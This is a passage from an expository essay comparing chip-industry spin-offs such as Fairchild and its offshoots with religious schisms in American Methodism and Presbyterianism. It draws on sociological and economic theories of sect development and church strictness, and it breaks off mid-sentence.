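Fairchild especially affects the figures behind the third regularity. Klepper divided 99 chip producers into the 43 that had ever ranked in the top 20 by sales and the 56 that had not. The top firms produced 73 spin-offs in 695 years of combined operation, or 0.105 per firm per year. The others produced 18 in 510 years, or 0.035 per firm per year. Without Fairchild's 24 spin-offs and its roughly 30 years of operation, the rate for the top firms falls to about 0.07, still twice that of the others. The top firms were well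 over ten times larger on average, so they produced fewer spin-offs relative to their size. Klepper doubts that this matters much, since founders tend to come from senior posts and a firm with ten times the staff doesn't have ten times as many of those posts.

The fourth regularity, that good firms have good spin-offs, does not show that spin-offs resemble their parents. Good firms may pass on a way of doing things, but they may also hire abler people, who would have done well with some other method. Or their employees may learn a general skill, such as how to bring a product to market, and use it to make something their old employer never made. *The origin and growth of industry clusters* (Klepper, 2010) put much weight on "organizational reproduction and heredity" in explaining why car producers clustered in Detroit and integrated circuit producers in Silicon Valley. Its data covered where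 every producer came from, where it was based and how it performed. These data can show that successful firms tend to have successful spin-offs, but a parent and its spin-off may still have little else in common.

### What founders take with them

The closest thing to a direct test of whether spin-offs inherit from their parents comes from the laser industry. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) models spin-offs as exploiting knowledge from their parents and tests the model on detailed data about every firm that entered the industry from its start through 1994. Including every entrant avoids the bias of studying only famous firms. The paper concludes that spin-offs inherit knowledge that "shapes their nature at birth". This supports a strong resemblance at the start, but it doesn't show whether the resemblance grows or fades as the firms get older.

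A laser spin-off's first product can be very close to its parent's. Klepper and Thompson describe one spin-off for each of the eight main types of laser, and most of the founders stayed with the type their employer had worked on and changed some feature of it. Spectra-Physics considered shrinking the helium-neon laser it sold for scanners but decided against it. An R&D manager who had worked on the project disagreed and left to found Uniphase, whose smaller laser led to the hand-held scanner. Candela declined to commercialize a smaller, cheaper dye laser, so its chief executive and two colleagues bought its research division and founded Cynosure to bring the laser to market. In both cases the parent and the spin-off sold the same kind of laser, with a difference in size that mattered commercially.

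Other founders wanted to continue work that their employer had dropped. When Xerox abandoned helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, some of its technical employees left and founded Omnichrome to keep making them. Chevrolet began similarly. William Durant had started work on a small car at Buick, part of General Motors, but bankers took over the company's management, forced him out and dropped the car. He then founded Chevrolet and concentrated on building a small car there. A spin-off of this kind may closely resemble its parent as it used to be and have little in common with it now, mainly because the parent decided to drop the product.

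Holbrook and colleagues studied inheritance in more depth but in far fewer firms. They used archives, interviews and insiders' accounts to trace the histories of Sprague, Motorola, Shockley's laboratory and Fairchild, which they chose because records survived and because the firms had different backgrounds and fates. Only Shockley and Fairchild are a parent and its spin-off. The eight who left Shockley to found Fairchild took with them the transistor he had dropped, skill in building processing equipment, and what Holbrook and colleagues call an "(anti-)lesson", that a firm must concentrate on bringing a marketable product to market. Intel's rule about research on the factory floor looks like the same kind of lesson. A spin-off can thus differ from its parent because its founders learned from the parent's failure.

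The four histories also suggest that differences can last because firms find it hard to switch strategies, even when they agree on which is best. The disagreement model leaves this out, since it assumes that people who agree about the best strategy will adopt it. Motorola and Sprague both came to see the advantages of putting a whole circuit on one piece of silicon. But they had specialized in hybrid circuits, which mount separate transistors on a ceramic base with printed wiring, and both found it very difficult to switch. The new method needed many related techniques at once, and people who had practised it held much of the knowledge. Motorola, which had a broad research programme and enough sales to pay for it, eventually succeeded. Sprague increased its research too late and never won a significant share of the market.

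Fairchild's trouble with MOS was similar. Its leaders saw that the technology was promising, but the company had built its skills and equipment around bipolar circuits. A parent and a spin-off may therefore come to agree on what works long before they do the same thing, and one of them may go out of business in the meantime. Four firms are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a lasting difference between two firms need not mean they still disagree.

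### The firms that disappeared

People remember Intel, AMD and National, but these three are a poor guide to Fairchild's other spin-offs. Fairchild produced eight of the 23 spin-offs founded in Silicon Valley between 1967 and 1969. Klepper names Intel, AMD and National because all three became leading producers. The usual story therefore leaves out five of the eight, even though these were Fairchild's best three years for spin-offs. Of Fairchild's 24 spin-offs in total, 18 are absent from Klepper and Thompson's list of leading firms.

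The Computer History Museum says that many Fairchild spin-offs failed because of weak products, bad timing or poor management, but doesn't say how many. It also reports that in 2014 a research analyst traced more than 92 public technology companies in the Bay Area, with a combined value of over $2 trillion, to Fairchild's founders and employees. That count includes only surviving public companies, so it can't be used to estimate a spin-off's chances of success.

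Klepper's data are better but also have gaps. His annual sales figures begin in 1974 and cover only the larger firms that sold chips to others, so a firm founded in 1962 could be missing because it failed, was bought or stayed small. Outside Silicon Valley, he could identify only the later and more prominent spin-offs. The accounts of why people left are also biased, because Klepper and Thompson drew them from histories and founders' own testimony, and founders of chip firms that closed after two years are rarely interviewed.

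Missing firms could make spin-offs look either more or less like their parents than they really were. Suppose ten spin-offs start in the same year, five using their parent's manufacturing process and five using another. The other process turns out to be worse, and four of the firms using it close. Five of the six remaining firms use the parent's process, so its share has risen from half to more than four-fifths, although no firm has switched. Someone who looked only at the survivors would think that spin-offs grow more like their parents. Such closures may partly explain why chip firms came to look alike in their use of the planar process.

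The opposite can also happen. A new firm that copies its parent exactly has to compete with a larger company that already has the customers. If such copies fail more often, the survivors will be the spin-offs that found their own product, and spin-offs will seem more original than they usually are.

Parent firms also disappear, and a spin-off can only be checked for convergence with its parent if both survive long enough to compare. Shockley's laboratory did not, and Fairchild was in decline while Intel grew. Klepper and Thompson mention three more parents, including Union Carbide's chip business, that left the industry soon after a group of employees left them. People may be most likely to leave when a firm is already in trouble. If so, the splits that produce the most interesting spin-offs are also those where the parent is least likely to last long enough for a comparison.

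## Methodism: what happens to a strict movement as it grows

Churches last longer than chip firms, which often disappear before anyone can check whether their spin-offs came to resemble them. Methodism began inside the Church of England in the 1730s, became a separate denomination, and then lost members to a series of stricter groups. The Church of England, the main American Methodist body and several of the stricter groups still exist, so we can follow the same kind of quarrel over nearly three centuries.

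### From societies to a church

John Wesley, a Church of England priest, organized his followers into societies that met for prayer and discipline while their members still attended the parish church. He taught them to seek holiness by living piously and avoiding worldly pursuits. According to *Schism in American Methodism* (Melton, 2021), early Methodists regarded full holiness as a lifelong goal that few would reach. Wesley did not want to found a new church, and he remained an Anglican priest until his death in 1791. British Methodists then gradually separated from the Church of England. In 1795 their conference let preachers give communion in chapels that wanted it, so Methodists in those chapels had less need of the parish church.

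American Methodists had left earlier, for reasons that had little to do with strictness. When Britain lost the Revolutionary War, almost all of Wesley's preachers went home. Francis Asbury stayed, and the American preachers named him a bishop with wide powers. They founded the Methodist Episcopal Church in 1784.

The new church was strict about slavery at first. In 1784 it required slaveholders to free the people they held, according to a 2023 Valley News column by Randall Balmer, who teaches religion at Dartmouth. By 1808 it had left the matter to regional conferences, and in 1832 its governing assembly, the General Conference, declined to discuss slavery at all. Melton connects this retreat with growing membership in the South. The church also played down holiness in these decades because its leaders wanted to convert a largely secular public and build a national denomination.

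### The groups that left

The dates below come from Melton, apart from the last row.

| Date | New body | Main issues | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | African Methodist Episcopal Church | Racism and control of church property | Still separate |
| 1830 | Methodist Protestant Church | Power of bishops, votes for laypeople | Joined the merger of 1939 |
| 1843 | Wesleyan Methodist Church | Slavery, bishops, loss of piety | Merged with another holiness church in 1968 |
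| 1844–45 | Methodist Episcopal Church, South | Slavery | Joined the merger of 1939 |
| 1860 | Free Methodist Church | Sale of pews, slavery and other reforms | Still separate |
| 1880s–1890s | Various holiness churches | Holiness and who had authority over it | Many merged with one another |
| 2022 | Global Methodist Church | Sexuality, property and church authority | Still separate |

The Wesleyan Methodists are the clearest case of a group leaving to restore an old standard. In the early 1840s a group of ministers demanded that the church return to its founding position on slavery. Most northern Methodists opposed slavery but favoured ending it gradually, and the leadership thought the abolitionists extreme. The dissenters withdrew in 1843, and 22 ministers and 6,000 former members formed a church without bishops. It forbade alcohol, tobacco, membership in secret societies and any compromise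 with slavery, and it required modest dress. Like several chip spin-offs, the new church took up a plan its parent had dropped.

The founders of the Free Methodists, in upstate New York, objected to selling church pews to members who could afford them and wanted the pews to be free. Their church expelled them for insubordination in 1858. They tried to stay by appealing to the General Conference of 1860, and started their own church only when it turned them down.

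The next wave followed an attempt to make the old church stricter. A movement to recover holiness began among Methodists in the 1840s, and the preacher Phoebe Palmer gave it new energy after the Civil War. She taught that because the Holy Spirit makes people holy, new Christians could ask for holiness at once instead of waiting a lifetime. Most of the northern bishops were more or less in favour of the movement during the 1870s. But ministers reported that members who considered themselves sanctified looked down on the rest, and church leaders realized they had no control over the movement's campgrounds. By the end of the decade the bishops had turned against it. Many supporters left during the 1880s and 1890s. Phineas Bresee, a retired Methodist minister, founded the Church of the Nazarene after a church official refused to appoint him to the Los Angeles mission where he was preaching. The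 new church later absorbed several small holiness groups and became one of the larger holiness denominations.

In the north-south split, by contrast, the southerners left because the church was still too strict about slavery for them. James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia, had inherited slaves, and he told the General Conference of 1844 that state law prevented him from simply freeing them. The conference approved a plan to divide the church, and the southerners organized their own the following year. Their new church was more at ease with the white society around it than the undivided church had been.

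The northern and southern churches reunited in 1939, together with the Methodist Protestants. The churches had converged, but which one moved toward the others varied by issue. The Methodist Protestants had left in 1830 partly to get rid of bishops, and most of them voted to rejoin a church with bishops. By then the two larger churches had met another of their old demands by giving laypeople seats in the governing conferences. The northern church conceded a great deal on race. The negotiators could not agree on where its black members would fit, so they put black conferences into a segregated division, the Central Jurisdiction. It lasted until 1968, when a further merger created the United Methodist Church.

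Even the reunion produced new splits. Some Methodist Protestant congregations refused to accept bishops again and formed at least five small denominations. A group in South Carolina claimed to be the continuing southern church and lost a six-year lawsuit over its property and name.

The African Methodist Episcopal Church became more like its parent church but did not reunite with it. Richard Allen, the black minister of Bethel church in Philadelphia, nearly lost the building when a court ordered it sold to pay damages to a member he had disciplined. He bought it back with his own savings. The denomination he organized in 1816 copied its parent's doctrine, worship and system of bishops, but gave local trustees more power over church property. As the denomination grew across the northern states, Bethel's trustees repeatedly misused that power, and in 1848 they in effect fired a minister whom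 the conference had appointed. A court ruled against them, and the denomination restored central control, so its main structural difference from its parent had largely disappeared within about a generation and a half. But the racism that had caused the split remained, and no predominantly black American denomination had merged with a predominantly white one by the time Melton wrote.

### Children and prosperity

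*The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), by the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr, is the classic statement of the theory of how sects change. A sect begins when people, usually poor, feel that the established churches have compromised with the world. Adults join by choice after a conversion, but their children belong because their parents do. The children have given up nothing to join, and the sect has to find a way to keep them. Meanwhile, its discipline makes members sober, hardworking and thrifty, so many of them prosper. They then have more to lose by offending their neighbours, and the group gradually accepts the society it once rejected, becoming what sociologists call a denomination. Poor people no longer feel at home in it, and some of them start a new sect.

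*Sects and Cults*, an encyclopedia article on this research, lists the causes as children, growing prosperity and the passage of time. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* adds the demands of keeping an organization going. Wesley had worried about prosperity because he thought that religion made people industrious and frugal, which made them rich, and that riches drew them back to the world. The British sociologist Bryan Wilson wrote in *Sect or Denomination* (1975) that members who have risen socially usually find emotional worship embarrassing and want buildings, robes and organs as good as those of older churches.

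The sale of pews fits this account well, since it gave richer members a visible advantage in church. The holiness churches, which had left Methodism to escape worldliness, also fit. Their first converts tended to be poor, and Melton writes that the generation after the Civil War rose economically. In the 1960s, about a lifetime after the break with Methodism, some of the most conservative members complained that worldliness had overtaken the holiness churches too, and left to organize stricter ones.

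The retreat over slavery is the best-dated concession in early American Methodism, but it fits Niebuhr's explanation less well. The church turned its rule into a regional option in only 24 years, from 1784 to 1808. That is about as fast as Niebuhr would expect, since he thought a sect could not outlast its founding generation. However, the church apparently gave way because it was recruiting in a region where many of the people it hoped to convert, or whose goodwill it needed, approved of slavery, not because thrifty Methodists had grown rich. A church can accommodate its surroundings like this before its first members have had time to prosper or raise children.

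### Tension as a scale

Older definitions of a sect combined many traits, such as voluntary membership, lay leadership, small size and poor members. Real groups had some of these traits and lacked others, which made it hard to say whether one group was more sect-like than another, or whether a group had become more or less sect-like over time. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson proposed a single criterion, which was whether a group accepts its social environment, as a church does, or rejects it, as a sect does. Stark and Bainbridge, in *The Future of Religion* (1985), turned this into a scale that measures how much tension a group has with the surrounding society.

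*Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (2018) divides tension into difference, separation and antagonism. A researcher could measure difference by comparing members' beliefs and habits with those of the general population, separation by counting how many of their friends and spouses are outsiders, and antagonism by asking how far each side disapproves of the other. The Wesleyans' ban on alcohol was a difference, and their ban on secret societies was a form of separation because it kept members out of lodges where they would have mixed with outsiders. The ill feeling between sanctified and ordinary Methodists was antagonism, although it was within a church.

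Tension depends on the society as well as the group. A rule against slaveholding caused far more trouble in Georgia than in Vermont. When the United States abolished slavery in 1865, the Wesleyans' tension with the law on this point ended without any change in their rules. A researcher would have to look at both the rules and the tension to see this, since the drop in tension alone could suggest that the Wesleyans had softened. *A New Look at Sect Development* argues more generally that a sect's development depends on its continuing interaction with its host society, and that most theories are based on fairly moderate sects in tolerant countries.

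Stark and Bainbridge also added a second explanation for why sect members' children do better than their parents. Suppose a sect recruits people who are poor partly because they score low on traits that help people get ahead. Such traits usually regress to the mean, which means that the children of people far from the average tend to be closer to it. In the simplest case,

expected score of children = m + r × (parents' score − m)

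where m is the population average and r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly children resemble their parents. If the average is 50, the converts average 30 and r is 0.4, their children will average 42. If the same rule holds again, their grandchildren will average 46.8. The sect has not had to make anyone thriftier.

This argument doesn't apply if law or prejudice keeps people poor, because the same barriers hold back their children. So it wouldn't explain well what happened to black Methodists under slavery and segregation.

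Everton (2005), in *Social Mobility and Sect Transformation*, argues that as more members of a sect acquire a stake in society, they become less willing to accept the disadvantages of holding radical beliefs and press for changes that will make the group respectable. These changes reduce the sect's tension with society, which attracts recruits of higher status, who press for further changes. This cycle continues until the sect has become a church, and people who still want a strict religion form new sects.

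Everton tested the part about mobility with American survey data from 1991 to 2000. The sample was 3,229 white men, and the analysis counted only those who had stayed in the religious tradition they grew up in. More than 80% of the conservative Protestants among them belonged to one of eleven groups, including the Southern Baptists and the Church of the Nazarene. About 21% of the conservative Protestants' fathers had held professional, managerial or similar jobs, compared with 37% of the fathers of mainline Protestants, the group that includes United Methodists. In Everton's model, conservative Protestants were about twice as likely as others to move up one step on a five-step occupational scale, and more than seven times as likely to move up four.

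The raw differences are small. Among farmers' sons, 27% of the conservative Protestants reached the top category, against 26% of Catholics and 23% of mainline Protestants. Everton takes the results as strong support for Stark and Bainbridge, but Niebuhr's explanation also predicts that sect members will rise. If regression to the mean were the full explanation, we might expect sons who start at the same level to rise about equally often whatever their religion. Any remaining advantage could therefore come from the sect's discipline. The study also leaves out people who prospered and moved to a more respectable church. If many did, their leaving removed some of the pressure on the sect to change. And because the study measures mobility, it can't show that mobility lowered any church's tension.

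### Why seeking converts matters

Niebuhr's theory treats all sects alike. Wilson's 1959 paper "An Analysis of Sect Development" divides them by how they see their purpose, into four types that *Sects and Cults* summarizes. Conversionist sects try to change the world by converting people, adventist sects wait for God to transform it, introversionist sects withdraw from it to cultivate their spiritual life, and gnostic sects offer special religious knowledge.

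Wilson thought conversionist sects were the most likely to become denominations, and by 1975 he had six reasons. The sect begins close to ordinary Protestantism, so the older denominations remain a standard of comparison. It also tends to tolerate them, and their laxer habits can spread to its members. Because it admits people for a change of heart, converts join easily and may care more about being saved than about belonging to the sect. Its campaigns need a central office and professional staff, who lose touch with ordinary members and come to know the doctrine better than those members do. The staff count converts because this is easy to do. Finally, the sect sends new members out to convert others before they have learned much, so they pass on an even vaguer version of its teaching.

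Wilson described the holiness movements as close to the conversionist type, and early American Methodism behaved much as he would expect, with its leaders playing down holiness to win converts. Methodist splinter groups also started close to their parent churches in doctrine. All those up to and including the Wesleyans kept the parent church's Articles of Religion intact and distinguished themselves by rules of conduct or forms of government. Such rules are easier to relax than a creed because a church can change them without admitting that its doctrine was wrong.

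A sect that withdraws avoids most of this. The Exclusive Brethren, who began in Dublin, once preached to the public but turned to preserving their own community. Wilson later described them as refusing to eat with outsiders, attend university, operate computers or watch television, and as becoming stricter over time. Few newcomers join who might dilute their beliefs. Some members of the United Brethren, a German-speaking church related to Methodism, also kept apart. During the Civil War they decided, under Amish influence, that it was wrong to bear arms voluntarily, and they left to form the United Christian Church, which has survived into the twenty-first century with fewer than a dozen congregations.

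Strict movements do not always become more lenient as they grow. The Jehovah's Witnesses have grown in many countries while remaining strict, and in some respects they have become stricter. According to Wilson, 108,000 of them made 23 million hours of house calls in Britain in 1989, about four hours a week each. Wilson classes them as an adventist sect, although few conversionist sects have tried harder to find converts.

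Wilson's comparison of the Witnesses with the Seventh-day Adventists suggests that it also matters whether a movement needs outsiders' approval. The Adventists built 150 hospitals and sanatoriums, two American universities and a large school system. They employed outsiders in their hospitals, where professional standards began to prevail over religious ones, and their ordained ministers compared themselves with the clergy of other churches. Later generations of Adventists became more liberal. The Witnesses run almost no hospitals, schools or charities, and use the state's services when they need them. Their preaching is done by unpaid or barely paid members, who meet many outsiders on the doorstep but have little other contact with them. The Witnesses do not need outsiders' approval to keep going.

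The Adventists have not become an ordinary denomination either. They keep Saturday as their Sabbath, most avoid meat, and they hold a doctrine about Christ's judgement in heaven that other Protestants reject. Wilson called them "a sect that would be, yet cannot be, a denomination". A group can apparently come to depend on outsiders and still keep some of its tension with the society around it, if its beliefs and habits make its members stand out and other churches are unwilling to accept them.

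### Churches that turn back, and sects that never grow

Niebuhr assumed that change went only one way, from sect to church. In *The new holy clubs*, Finke and Stark use evidence from Methodist pastors and congregations to argue that churches can become stricter again under certain conditions, especially if they depend on attracting and keeping members. The title recalls Wesley's student group at Oxford. The holiness revival had already shown that pressure for strictness could come from inside a large church and win over many of its leaders, though they could quickly withdraw their support.

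*The Churching of America, 1776-2005*, also by Finke and Stark, finds that the American groups that gained the most members were those that demanded traditional belief and sacrifice. So strictness can help a group grow, and growth can then make the group less strict. These effects need not contradict each other, because they can occur at different times, but a survey of churches in a single year could associate growth with either strictness or laxity.

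The theory also rests mostly on groups that succeeded. *The Patterns, Sources, and Implications of Rapid Church Growth within International Seventh-day Adventism* (2019) estimates that probably hundreds of new religious groups form worldwide each year, and notes that most come to nothing. Only a tiny fraction grow much, and most of those eventually stagnate and decline. Stark and Bainbridge did compile data on American-born sects as a whole, but they recorded only a few rough features of each, which makes it hard to trace how tension changed within any of them. Most new sects stay small, or disappear without converging with the mainstream, so Niebuhr's sequence is best read as an account of the few that attract large numbers of people.

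The latest Methodist split is too recent to test the theory, and measures of its size depend heavily on when congregations were counted. The Global Methodist Church began operating in May 2022, as United Methodist conservatives lost confidence that their church would maintain its ban on gay clergy and same-sex weddings. Melton reported in 2021 that its organizers planned to let local congregations own their buildings, breaking with the Methodist tradition of holding property in common. In the Valley News, Balmer cited a survey in which only 6.1% of United Methodist congregations had decided to leave, and 58% of those had joined the new church. He suggested that conservatives had overestimated their strength. But congregations were still leaving, and by the end of 2023 about a quarter of those in the United States had left.

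The United Methodists removed the bans in 2024. The two churches moved apart on sexuality because the parent changed while the new church kept the old rule. The Wesleyans who left in 1843 were also holding to something their church had once required. It is too early to know whether the Global Methodists will keep their rule when they have a second generation and a larger organization to maintain.

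### What the theory predicts

Together, the theory and its exceptions predict that a strict group's tension with society will fall if it grows and also depends on outsiders for recruits, money, staff or recognition. Growth alone is not enough, as the Jehovah's Witnesses show. The more the group needs people who do not share its beliefs, the harder its unusual rules become to maintain. As it relaxes them, some members will leave and form a new group that claims to restore the original standard. That group will face the same pressure if it also grows and comes to depend on outsiders.

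The emphasis on dependence on outsiders is inferred from the Methodist record and Wilson's comparison of a few sects, so it is less certain than the observation that many successful sects soften. A group that grew for two generations, relied heavily on outsiders throughout and kept its original tension with society would count against this inference. The Adventists come close, but they have relaxed in several ways.

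A sect whose tension falls also does not necessarily become more like its parent church, because the parent may be relaxing at the same time. Suppose tension is scored from 0 to 100, and a sect at 80 leaves a church at 40. Fifty years later the sect has fallen to 45 and the church to 5. The sect is now almost where its parent stood at the split, but the gap between them is still 40. Its founders would probably think it had become the church they left, while an outsider comparing the two now would find them as different as before.

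## The Presbyterian split of 1936 and a century of American schisms

A strict group and its parent can also grow further apart while the strict group barely changes. Something close to this happened after the Presbyterian Church in the United States of America split in 1936. The split began as a quarrel over who could send missionaries abroad, and a small group of conservatives left and founded a stricter church. That church still exists, as does a successor to the one they left.

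### Two mission boards

The older dispute was about how far a minister could depart from traditional doctrine. In 1910, 1916 and 1923 the General Assembly, the church's national governing body, required new ministers to affirm five beliefs, including that the Bible contains no errors and that Jesus was born of a virgin. Almost 1,300 ministers signed the Auburn Affirmation of 1924, which protested this requirement. They were a little over an eighth of all ministers, according to *What Is the OPC?* (2022), a booklet from the Orthodox Presbyterian Church, which the conservatives later founded. In 1929 a reorganization gave liberals a share in running Princeton Theological Seminary. Four professors resigned and helped to found a rival seminary, Westminster, in Philadelphia. Its main founder was J. Gresham Machen, a New Testament scholar and the church's leading opponent of liberal theology.

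None of this split the church. In 1932 *Re-Thinking Missions*, the report of an inquiry into Protestant missions, played down the claim that people can be saved only through Christ. Machen thought the report betrayed Christianity, according to EBSCO's reference article on the report. When the General Assembly backed its own mission board, he and others set up the Independent Board for Presbyterian Foreign Missions in 1933. Machen largely paid for the new board himself, and it sent its first missionaries to China in 1934, according to Ligonier Ministries' *Machen & the Meaning of Missions*, a sympathetic account.

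The General Assembly of 1934 ordered Machen to leave the new board and likened refusing to support the official missions to refusing to take communion. He would not leave unless the church could prove him wrong from the Bible and its own confession. His presbytery, the regional body of ministers and elders, tried him for breaking his ordination vows and suspended him in 1935. On 1 June 1936 the General Assembly, sitting as the church's highest court, rejected his appeal and those of several allies.

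Ten days later the dissenters founded the Presbyterian Church of America. The booklet counts 34 ministers, 17 elders and 79 other members at the founding, while Ulster Worldly's *Founding Ministers of the OPC* counts 36 ministers from the minutes. The founders claimed the "true spiritual succession" of the old church and hoped that many conservatives would follow, but few did. The old church sued them over the name and won. In February 1939, after debating from noon until nearly midnight, the new church renamed itself the Orthodox Presbyterian Church (OPC).

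Robert Marsden, who ran the new church's missions committees from 1938, wrote a history, *The First Ten Years*, for its tenth anniversary. Though thoroughly partisan, he pointed out that liberal theology had existed in the old church long before 1936, and he did not claim it had caused the split. He thought a new church became necessary because the General Assembly had put its own authority above the Bible's and no appeal remained. Shockley's staff also left only after an appeal over his head had failed.

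### A second split within a year

By June 1937 the new church had 128 ministers, and they were already quarrelling. A minority wanted the church to declare itself against drinking alcohol and to explicitly protect premillennialists, who believe that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign on earth. The majority opposed drunkenness but refused to make a rule they could not find in the Bible. Marsden wrote that they were as ready to fight people who added to Scripture as they had been to fight liberals who subtracted from it.

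Machen might have held the two sides together, but he had died of pneumonia on 1 January. In June the minority lost the vote for moderator by 23 to 7. About thirty ministers resigned that summer, and many of them helped to found the Bible Presbyterian Church. The home missions committee lost nearly half its income, and in September 1938 its missionaries received 31% of their already small allowance.

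The people who left in 1937 were stricter about personal conduct, while those who stayed were stricter about the confession, so a single scale from lax to strict does not describe the two churches well. Marsden thought the founders had a common enemy but different aims, which they discovered once they were no longer in the same church as that enemy.

The two churches remain separate after 89 years, but they have become friendlier. In June 2026 the OPC's General Assembly supported the Bible Presbyterian Church's application to join a council of conservative Presbyterian and Reformed churches that the OPC belongs to, according to *92nd General Assembly Report (2026)* (Cooke, 2026).

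### Ninety years later

The old church's northern and southern branches, which had split in 1861, reunited in 1983 as the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), or PC(USA). It had 3.1 million members then and 1,019,003 in 2025, according to Presbyterian Outlook's *PC(USA) membership decline slows, but congregations continue to close*. That is a fall of about two-thirds, although the article puts it at 39%. The OPC had 33,941 members at the end of 2025, including 8,367 baptized children. Its communicants, the full members who may take communion, grew from 4,225 in 1938 to 24,973, about 2% a year. The PC(USA) is still 30 to 40 times larger, depending on whether the OPC's children are counted.

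The two churches are further apart in doctrine than their predecessors were in 1936. The OPC holds that the Bible has no errors, ordains only men, and requires its ministers, elders and deacons to adopt the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of belief. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) ordains women and affirms same-sex marriage, neither of which was at issue in the trials of 1936. Most of the change has been in the parent church. If anything, the OPC began by returning to older doctrine, adopting the confession as it stood before the parent church amended it in 1903.

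A schism can itself widen the gap between the two sides, because those who leave can no longer vote against change in the old church. This effect must have been small in 1936. If 1,300 ministers were about an eighth of the total, the old church had roughly 10,000 ministers, and the new one did not enroll much more than 1% of that number in its first year. Later departures were larger. In 2012, when other conservatives launched a new body called ECO, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) released 110 congregations to other denominations, up from 21 the year before, according to Christianity Today's *New Presbyterian Body Aims for Orthodoxy with Less Bureaucracy* (2012).

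The OPC has moved a little towards its parent in how it runs itself. Its founders feared central power so much that, as far as practicable, they let nobody sit on more than one standing committee. In the 1940s the assembly declined to continue a committee on the church's relations with society, which some members feared would become a "super-committee" like the old church's General Council. Today a Committee on Coordination oversees budgets and coordinates the other committees. This committee looks at least a little like what the founders feared, though it may have far less power.

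Nearly all the first congregations of the Orthodox Presbyterian Church (OPC) lost their buildings to the old church. As another safeguard, OPC congregations still own their property and can leave by voting to do so at two successive meetings. The African Methodist Episcopal Church, by contrast, gave up local control of property.

### Why strict demands can keep a small church going

In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) argued that a church can benefit from asking a lot of its members, even though they could leave for an easier one. He treated religion as a club good, something that members produce and enjoy together, such as worship, friendship or help in hard times. The more each member contributes, the more everyone benefits. A free rider enjoys the singing and calls the minister when ill but contributes little. A burdensome rule, even a pointless one, can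 drive free riders away because half-hearted membership is no longer worth the trouble.

Suppose a congregation has ten members. Six are committed and give five hours a week each, and the other four give none, so the average is three hours. Say that membership is worth twice the average to the committed six and half the average to the others, or 6 and 1.5. The church then adopts an embarrassing dress code that reduces the value of membership by 3 for everyone. The four leave, because membership would now be worth less than nothing to them. The average among the remaining six rises to five hours, which makes membership worth 10 to them. Subtracting 3 for the dress code leaves 7, more than the 6 they had before. The four have no reason to return, because membership would be worth only 2.5 to them before subtracting the 3. But if the dress code reduced the value by 5, the six would be left with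 5 each and would have been better off without it.

A strict church forces potential members to "participate fully or not at all", according to extracts from Iannaccone's later work in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008). Strictness may also change the behaviour of those who stay. *Exporting Christianity* emphasizes that strict doctrine limits members' access to secular goods, which gives them more reason to take part in church life. For example, someone whose church forbids dances and bars has fewer other ways to spend an evening.

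Economists have found problems with this theory. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, argued that people often contribute more as they get used to a church, so a free rider may be a future member. Strict churches turn away the least promising free riders but tolerate some others, while ultra-strict churches end up able to recruit only their members' children. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, argued that the theory explains strict churches well but doesn't explain why more moderate ones also survive. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth*, which used two American surveys from 2000 and 2005, found that prohibitions affected a congregation's growth only when they suited the kind of people it could hope to attract.

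The early OPC fits Iannaccone's account fairly well. A minister who joined gave up the security of a large denomination, and a congregation usually gave up its building, so few people would have joined casually. Marsden reported that annual giving per communicant rose from $30.17 in 1940 to $54.30 in 1944–45, more than double the figure in most churches. In 2025, morning attendance was about 80% of total membership, although such counts normally include visitors.

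But the OPC is stricter on some matters than others. It refused to forbid alcohol, and ordinary members need only agree to be taught from the confession, not accept all of it. Strictness also doesn't explain why the OPC is so small, because the Presbyterian Church in America is also conservative and had 400,751 members in 2024, according to The Christian Post's *Presbyterian Church in America sees increase in baptisms, giving*.

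One theory holds that sects soften as members' children take over, and the OPC is also old enough for this to apply. However, only 30 of the ministers and elders who were delegates at its 2026 assembly had grown up in the denomination, while 106 had come from other churches. People who switch to a strict church as adults presumably choose it partly for its strictness, so they may resist making the church less strict. This could help explain how the OPC has stayed distinct for ninety years, although the delegates may not be typical of its members.

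### Sixty-eight schisms

The OPC is only one case, and a group that had disappeared or rejoined its parent would have attracted less attention. Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, studied schisms in general and cited the 1936 break as typical. In their view, nearly every denomination contains enough disagreement to split over, so disagreement can't explain the timing of a split. Someone also has to build a rival national organization and persuade existing congregations to support it. They expected splits when leaders tried to centralize power. The Methodists, for example, had argued about slavery since 1784 but divided only after the General Conference moved against a slaveholding bishop.

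Sutton and Chaves collected the histories of 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations that existed at some time between 1890 and 1990 and ever had at least 1,000 members. These denominations had 68 schisms, about two every three years and never more than three in one year. The data consist of 9,358 records, each covering one denomination in one year, and 8,125 of them include the membership figures needed for the main models. Sutton and Chaves assigned each schism to the parent denomination.

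They used event-history models, which estimate how the rate of an event depends on circumstances that change over time. The rate r is roughly the chance that a denomination will split in a given year:

log r = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The logarithm is natural, each x is a circumstance such as size, and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. The equation gives the logarithm of the rate, so each circumstance multiplies the rate instead of adding to it.

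In the final model, the coefficient for the logarithm of membership is 0.435, so a denomination ten times as large as another has about 2.7 times the rate of schism. This may be because larger denominations contain more kinds of people or because their leaders find it harder to control so many congregations, but Sutton and Chaves could not tell which.

Churches in the main liberal federation, the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, split at a rate about 71% lower (a coefficient of −1.225). Membership in a conservative federation made no difference. Sutton and Chaves concluded that liberal churches split less because they tolerate more disagreement, not because they belong to a federation. They admitted that their sample left out most members of the conservative federations.

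Society-wide conditions had no detectable effect on schisms. Sutton and Chaves had expected no effect from resources, which they measured by the Protestant share of the population, the rate of business failures and the number of Protestant periodicals. They had also expected more schisms in times of conflict, but found no effect of recent wars, immigration or schisms in other denominations. War and immigration are crude measures of social conflict, though, and the data start too late to cover the conflict over slavery. A denomination's form of government, its ethnic identity and whether it had a seminary made no clear difference either.

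### The years after a merger or a schism

The remaining terms concern how long ago a denomination last went through a founding, a merger or a schism. After a founding or merger, the rate t years later is

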